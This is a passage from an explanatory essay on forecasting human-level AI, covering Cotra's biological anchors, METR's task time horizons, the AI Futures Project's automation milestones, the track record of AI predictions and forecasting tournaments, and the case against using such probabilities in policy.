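Here are the results of Cotra's model, as Karnofsky reported them in 2021, alongside the two calculations based on years of failure. The rule of succession here starts from the end of 2020, as Davidson's figures do.

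| Method | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 20% | 38% | 55% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | more than 50% (50% by about 2055) | about 80% |

Only Cotra's biological anchors model supports a median near 2060, and it provided most of the modelling support for Karnofsky's estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. Karnofsky used Davidson's report more narrowly, to judge how strong the evidence for transformative AI this century needed to be.

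Cotra soon moved to earlier dates. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI forecasts in 2024, her personal forecast had been close to her model's output in 2020. In 2022 she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. People who cited "50% by 2060" late that year were therefore using a date that Cotra, who built the main model behind it, had already abandoned. In the 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Erdil, she said the biggest change was in what she expected developers to build. In 2020 she had seen a large language model with some additional engineering as one of several possibilities, some of which needed much more training. By 2023 she saw it as the default.

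### The growth of the world economy

The economic argument is a prediction about economic growth rather than about a machine. Its usual threshold is "explosive growth", meaning the world economy grows by more than 30% a year, doubling in under three years. Karnofsky cites a projection based on long-run economic history that reaches this threshold between 2043 and 2065. A separate report concluded more cautiously that economics gives no good reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century.

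The projection's agreement with the AI forecasts of the time gives those forecasts less support than it seems to. The projection requires something to restart the loop between resources and ideas that Karnofsky described, and the obvious candidate is AI that can replace researchers. If AI plays that role, the projection assumes that such AI will exist, so it isn't independent evidence of when it will arrive. It is better evidence of how large the consequences would be.

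### The length of tasks that AI can finish

The forecasts of 2025 and 2026 rely much more on what AI systems can do. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve passes 50%. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

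An agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent itself works.

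Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is a little over six doublings away. Models will reach it in autumn 2028 if the current rate holds, or in mid-2030 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. For a one-year horizon to take until 2060, the doubling time would have to lengthen to more than five years.

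METR's measurements of long tasks are rough. In its January 2026 update, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. But errors of this kind have little effect on the date projected from the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. At the current rate, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the projected date by a little over four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

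The statistician William Fithian raised a subtler problem, which is that multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had already passed this easy stretch by early 2025, so the finding counts more against the old seven-month trend than against the faster recent one. Still, it shows that difficulty can rise very little over part of the scale, and it may rise sharply for longer tasks.

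Cotra, who now works at METR, argued in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that most month-long software projects can be split into tasks of a few weeks or less. Long projects could therefore be easier for AI than their length suggests. If AI managers could split the work well, agents that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. She expected this to work only partly, because people on a long project benefit from understanding all of it.

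The same essay shows how hard even a one-year forecast is. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. A new model reached about 12 hours in February, so in March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, though METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

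The larger difficulty is extrapolating from software tasks to human-level AI. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. The people it timed were more like new hires than experienced staff, and the tasks were well specified and easy to score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google.

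If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by only five doublings, or about 18 months. But Naam also found that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, the lag will keep increasing, and forecasters won't be able to convert a date for the benchmark into a date for real work.

METR's November tests, which included work that calls for judgement, point to a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by checking its answers automatically, but they can't easily check a choice of research direction this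 way because it may take years to prove right or wrong.

### Automating AI research

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads, forecasts the point at which AI takes over AI research and then speeds it up. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a scenario in which this happens in 2027. That was their most likely single year, and their median dates were somewhat later. Their more recent forecasts concern three milestones:

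- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Only the last comes close to HLMI, and even it leaves out physical work.

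In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead used METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. But nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. By August, the three preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

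The simple version in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the speedup beyond normal pace (1 in a twofold speedup) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speedup. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, the extra speed would have to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date would be just one year later, in mid-2029. The doubling time matters more, and Kokotajlo based it partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own productivity.

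The full forecasts in August combined several methods and assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

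Lifland's forecast had an early median but a very long tail. His median for this milestone, the easiest of the three, was less than four years away, yet he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of research at Anthropic that led the AI Futures team to change its forecasts in less than a week. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. The AI Futures team took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had sped progress up 1.7 times. In August, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

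Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. For one estimate, they ran their model with many different settings and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

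Several methods gave similar dates, but they aren't independent of one another, because METR's estimate, the employee surveys and a chart of how much research AI has automated all come from one company. Outsiders also can't check METR's estimate very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

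Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that Anthropic may have sped up partly because its researchers had more computing power for experiments, a possibility METR didn't rule out. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power.

He also doubts the self-reported speedups, which reached 12-fold in an informal poll. He calculated that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 times for the individual researcher, and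 only 1.10 to 1.12 times for AI progress as a whole. He expects the true effect to be only a little higher, which would considerably weaken the November forecasts because they depend on a speedup of 1.7 times.

### How it could still take until the 2060s

Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR measured progress in automating AI research, while people who expect human-level AI to take decades usually doubt the next step, from automated research to expertise in other fields. A Superhuman AI Researcher might still lack the data to become a superb surgeon, diplomat or factory manager. Somebody would have to collect that data, and in many fields results come in slowly.

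Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch, made a broader case in the 2023 dialogue. All three participants forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years, Cotra's was 13, and Erdil's was 40, or about 2063.

He reached his estimate without rejecting models like Cotra's. He said he would have more or less agreed with her if he had been sure that they were right. But he gave only a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and think such a model had captured most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear route to AGI and would expect a long wait. Suppose the chance of AGI within 40 years is 85% if the models are right and 15% if they are wrong. Giving each case half the weight makes the overall chance 50%.

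Erdil also had more specific reasons. He expected unforeseen problems to keep appearing, and he was wary of any argument with an extraordinary conclusion, such as a thousandfold rise in human energy use within 10 or 20 years. He also thought AI systems were poor at transferring what they had learned from one kind of task to another. If that continued, AI would have large economic effects but might never fully automate research or greatly speed up chipmaking.

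Kokotajlo answered that people underestimate how long their own projects will take, but that this is no reason to expect an established trend to run at half speed. Cotra replied that developers could train AI directly on AI research, so it would need little transfer to become good at it. Later events have supported her on this point, because even on Tadepalli's lower figures, AI contributes to AI research. These events also make it harder to give the compute-based models only a 50% chance of being broadly right. If that chance is 80% and the other figures in the example stay the same, the chance within 40 years rises to 71%.

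Given where things stood in late 2026, human-level AI would take until the 2060s only if the trends broke down and stayed that way for decades. A slowdown alone probably wouldn't delay it that long. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a post from early that year, predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning, the training method behind many of the recent gains, took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. It still put the median wait for AGI at three years. Cotra expected growth in computation to slow once developers had bought up the readily available chips and had to wait for new factories, but her median was still in the 2030s.

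A more plausible cause of delay is a lasting gap between AI's ability to do work that a computer can check and its ability to do work that needs judgement. AI might write nearly all software by 2030 and still need people to decide what is worth doing, if it can learn that judgement only from experience of real consequences, separately in each field. Physical work could also cause a delay, because HLMI includes tasks like repairing old houses. But it would add 30 years only if AI systems that were already better engineers than any human still couldn't solve the problems of robotics in that time.

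Governments could also delay human-level AI on purpose. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and most of the other models extend trends from years in which nobody did. A long international halt would make all of their dates wrong, but it would not show that their assumptions about the technology were wrong.

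## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

People have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and every forecast whose date has passed was wrong, so sceptics reasonably ask why newer ones should be any better. But until somebody builds human-level AI, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. The failed forecasts would therefore all be too optimistic even if just as many others were too pessimistic. A fairer test also needs forecasts of things that have since happened, such as AI systems reaching a certain exam score, and most of those forecasts are recent.

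### Predictions from the 1950s to the 1970s

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match forty years later. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", and critics have quoted the line ever since. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early predictions for Open Philanthropy, found that the prediction is less extreme in context. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it isn't clear that he meant anything like HLMI.

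In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, sixteen years later than his earlier date.

A journalist may have invented the most extravagant prediction of the period. In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. The same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and said a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

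In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first two groups were wrong, since no such computer existed in 2022. The largest group may still be right, though their answer was easy to get right because it had no end date.

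The famous predictions were more optimistic than the field as a whole. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up collection of 65 public predictions, contains six from before 1980, and all six put AI less than 30 years away. The median answer in the 1972 survey was about 50 years. Surveys in later decades also gave dates roughly ten years later than those in public statements by similar people, presumably because someone who expects a revolution soon has more reason to announce it.

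The failed early forecasts of human-level AI came largely from one generation of researchers, who had almost no experience of how hard the problem was. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs for narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders.

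### Is AI always twenty years away?

A common joke has it that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 95 dated predictions. They classed 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert, and in each class more than a third put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts had no visible advantage over anyone else and that current predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. (They found little support for another popular theory, that experts predict AI just in time to save themselves from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.)

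Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data contained no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each prediction was made, in which one option was "expert authority". As a result, Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

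Armstrong then compared four groups. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. This comparison can't show which group is most accurate.

After the correction, forecasts still clustered around twenty years in every group except the last. But forecasters aren't necessarily wrong to keep predicting a date the same distance away. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is 0.97ᵗ, which falls to 50% at about 23 years, so their median forecast is 23 years away. If AI still hasn't arrived ten years later and they still believe the 3%, their median will again be 23 years away. This person might be perfectly calibrated even though a list of their predicted dates would look foolish.

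AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a subtler problem with Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of failed predictions with the whole collection. Even if people's habits never change, the failed predictions should have shorter timelines. If every year from 1980 to 2010 one person had predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30, then by the end of 2010, 21 of the 10-year predictions would have failed, along with 11 of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. If the failed predictions instead resemble the whole collection, that suggests later predictors behaved differently from earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. A direct comparison is more favourable to them, because predictions from before and after 2000 do look similar.

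Their best argument, which doesn't depend on the data, is that people become good at a judgement by making it repeatedly and soon finding out whether they were right. Nobody has seen human-level AI arrive, and a researcher who gives a date 40 years away will probably retire before learning whether it was correct. This is a good reason to distrust an expert's feeling about the date, but it applies less to a forecast that someone has broken down into parts and tested along the way.

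### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done much of the most careful research on expert forecasting. In his first large project, published in 2005, experts gave probabilities for political and economic events up to 25 years away. Each question had a fixed set of answers, so Tetlock could compare the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" that chose at random. By 2005 he had results mostly for forecasts of up to five years, and accuracy fell towards chance over that period. Tetlock has written that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

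People often cite Tetlock's earlier work as proof that long-range forecasting is impossible. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser examined the figures and found that accuracy declined less over five years than he had assumed from secondhand accounts. Tetlock's later project, which identified the superforecasters, is even weaker evidence about long-range forecasting, because most of its questions were about events one to six months away. A forecast made in 2022 about 2060 covers 38 years, more than 70 times as long as six months.

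Muehlhauser searched for better evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found almost none. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so the share they got right means little. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure but a bad one for someone who claimed to be 90% sure. There was also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending the existing trend, so it is hard to tell whether they were difficult to get right.

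The surveys of AI researchers avoid the first two problems, since they define HLMI and ask for probabilities. But nobody can score those probabilities yet, and even when HLMI arrives, a single event will be weak evidence of their accuracy. Sceptics who maintain that long-range forecasts always fail have no better evidence. So far, we can only check how well the same kinds of people have forecast AI over shorter periods.

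### The researchers' record after six years

The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked about 32 specific tasks as well as HLMI. Levermore checked the task forecasts in early 2023 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023). He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were.

He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 10% forecast adds 0.81 to the total if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

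The researchers scored 0.19, only slightly better than the 0.21 that a person would have scored by knowing that AI would manage ten of the 32 tasks, but not which ones, and giving each a 31% chance. But they were about right on the overall pace. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as soon, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27. They underestimated progress in writing text and code and overestimated it in games and robotics. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found only one prediction that they were 90% sure of and got wrong, that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds.

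This is the best evidence that AI researchers know something about the future of their field. It makes the later surveys more puzzling, because they gave later dates for most of the tasks they repeated, just before progress accelerated. Even a perfect record on six-year forecasts would not show that the same people can forecast 45 years ahead.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some in AI and others in fields such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 were known.

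Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
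| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results weren't independent, but if they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. Language models became much better at reasoning than most people had expected in 2022, and that probably accounts for most of the surprise in every row. So this looks more like one large mistake than four separate ones, which makes it weaker evidence of a permanent bias.

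The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Progress may have been slower than expected partly because these technologies require expensive plants. A forecaster who used the pace of progress in climate technology to predict AI, or the reverse, would have done worse.

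Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which simple rules predict well. Still, the result fits what Armstrong concluded earlier in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, that models tend to be more reliable than expert judgement. It counts somewhat in favour of trend-based forecasts of AI and against asking people for a date.

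One purpose of the tournament was to find out whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100, including human extinction, so the most accurate forecasters had no shared long-range view to which others could defer. The superforecasters' failure to predict the olympiad gold is therefore a weak reason to dismiss their long-range views, and their record in geopolitics is a weak reason to trust them.

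*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that in the same tournament, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters' date is similar to those from the surveys of researchers, but it is for a different event. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with a questioner trying to expose it as a machine and learning an old Atari game in at most 100 hours of play. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or bring about a comparable transformation.

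Some forecasters also contradicted themselves. In the follow-up, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that by 2070 the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year, but the median chance for 2100 was only 3%. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070, so if every forecaster had been consistent, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high. The gap is small, but it suggests that people don't have a settled forecast when asked about 2070 and may make one up on the spot.

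### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasters knew much more about language models, and some of them did well. AI Digest (2025) collected forecasts from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Benchmark | At the start | Forecast | Result |
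|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's respondents expected enormous progress in one year, and on the whole they were right. Some lucky timing helped their forecasts for FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, which AI Digest found was already above the median forecast that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. Those who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

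The same respondents' forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts from a wider range of people, including his own as a member of the LEAP expert panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue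 by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that a reader would have done quite well by allowing six to 18 months for whatever these leaders expected within six. The AI 2027 scenario, which seemed outlandish to many people when it came out, has proved one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. It underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning about $65 billion.

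Todd believed in rapid progress beforehand, so he may be biased in judging the forecasts. But most of his comparisons are with published scores, and several of them count against his view. More importantly, bold public predictions still often fail. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent ones, and only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The four failures were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, one about how much code AI would write, and one about AI agents joining the workforce.

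Three of those four failures were about AI taking over people's work, which is also where cautious forecasters have done best. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Many people who expect human-level AI soon made the same forecast, so its success doesn't favour those who think human-level AI is far off. It does show that very capable AI can exist for a while without changing the whole economy. Revenue is awkward for both sides, because customers were paying for AI much sooner than even enthusiasts had expected, while the national statistics hardly moved.

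### A famous open problem in mathematics

The largest recorded error concerns mathematics. The surveys asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2023 the researchers put this 27 years away, in about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd reports that when AI Impacts surveyed researchers again at the end of 2024, the median date was later, at about 2054.

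Todd reports that in September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids move. Formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, AI did in less than two years what the researchers had expected to take nearly 30.

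A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, but anyone who held that view would have given the first two years only a small chance. People who follow AI more closely also missed it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict anything like what happened, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

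Todd had expected a gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala made the same distinction in 2012. They argued that people can forecast the results of steady work quite well but not when insights will come, which is why mathematicians seldom guess when someone will solve a major problem. On that view, researchers should have spread their probability over a very wide range of dates, including the next few years. Many of them seem to have assumed that if a problem was hard for people, AI must be far from solving it.

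The order of events was at least as surprising as the speed. In 2023 researchers expected HLMI in 2047, three years before they expected AI to solve a famous problem in mathematics. They apparently thought AI would be able to do every ordinary job first. Instead, it was solving major open problems while people still worked as plumbers, nurses and office managers. The researchers may simply have been wrong about which tasks are hard for AI. If so, its success in mathematics is much weaker evidence that HLMI is close than the order of their forecasts would suggest.

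### From missed forecasts to a date for human-level AI

Recent forecasts have mostly predicted that AI capabilities would arrive later than they did. Forecasts for human-level AI may also be too late, and forecasters have responded by moving their estimates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the central estimates from prediction markets and computing-power models moved from around the middle of the century to the 2030s in about five years.

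Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds. Someone who expects to move a forecast earlier next year already has a reason to move it today. So when a group keeps revising in one direction, it has probably been reacting too slowly. Todd's account of his own errors fits this. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether a burst of progress would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. Even Lifland and colleagues, whose forecasts were among the earliest, called the acceleration they inferred in November 2026 "very unexpected".

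Past forecasting errors don't justify moving the survey date by a fixed amount, because their size and direction depend on the period and the subject. Moving all the 2016 researchers' dates much earlier would have made their forecasts less accurate over the next six years. A correction based on the failures of the 1960s would have made the forecasts of 2022 worse. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human-level AI itself.

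When a benchmark forecast turns out wrong, how much the forecast date for HLMI should change depends on how likely the actual result was under each competing view. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a fast view, which implies an 80% chance of HLMI by 2045, and a slow view, which implies 20%. The overall chance is 50%. AI then reaches a high score years early, which was three times as likely under the fast view as under the slow view. The weight on the fast view rises to 75% and the overall chance to 65%. If the early score had been equally likely under both views, the overall chance would stay at 50%, even if the score was very surprising.

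Some people who expect human-level AI to arrive late still expect rapid progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. Among the 421 forecasters for 2025, those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but they were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The 2025 results gave almost no reason to prefer either group's dates. They did count against the many people who have based late dates on slow progress in mathematics or programming.

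The early history of AI shows the risk of reading too much into one milestone. Muehlhauser quotes an account of researchers in the 1950s and 1960s who thought that a machine capable of great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. The programs that eventually overtook the best players could only play chess, and human-level AI didn't follow. AI's success at mathematics in 2026 is a better sign than its success at chess was in 1997, because general-purpose models that are good at mathematics can also write software, answer legal questions and use a computer. But a computer can check mathematics, so success there is only weak evidence of how soon these models could run a hospital ward or a building site.

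## Whether such probabilities should guide public policy

A forecaster with no track record can still be right, but a government that acts on a forecast has to explain why it believed the forecast. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no government could do this for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Some of their reasons also count against a 50% chance of human-level AI by the 2060s, but others hardly apply to it.

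### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would believe it without seeing their evidence. They think only three things could convince a sceptic: past cases, a theory of how the event would come about, or the judgement of a forecaster who has often been right.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from past accidents among similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city. Choosing this reference class always takes judgement, but the choice matters more for some events than for others. For car accidents, it might change the estimate by 20%. For a country leaving the euro, which no country had done, a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial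 revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases show nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. This works because asteroid impacts are purely physical. The future of AI depends on inventors, companies and governments, and nobody has a comparable theory of how they behave.

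The remaining basis for such probabilities is judgement, and here Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on a chart, so the top of the experts' range is at least 100 times the bottom of the superforecasters'. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

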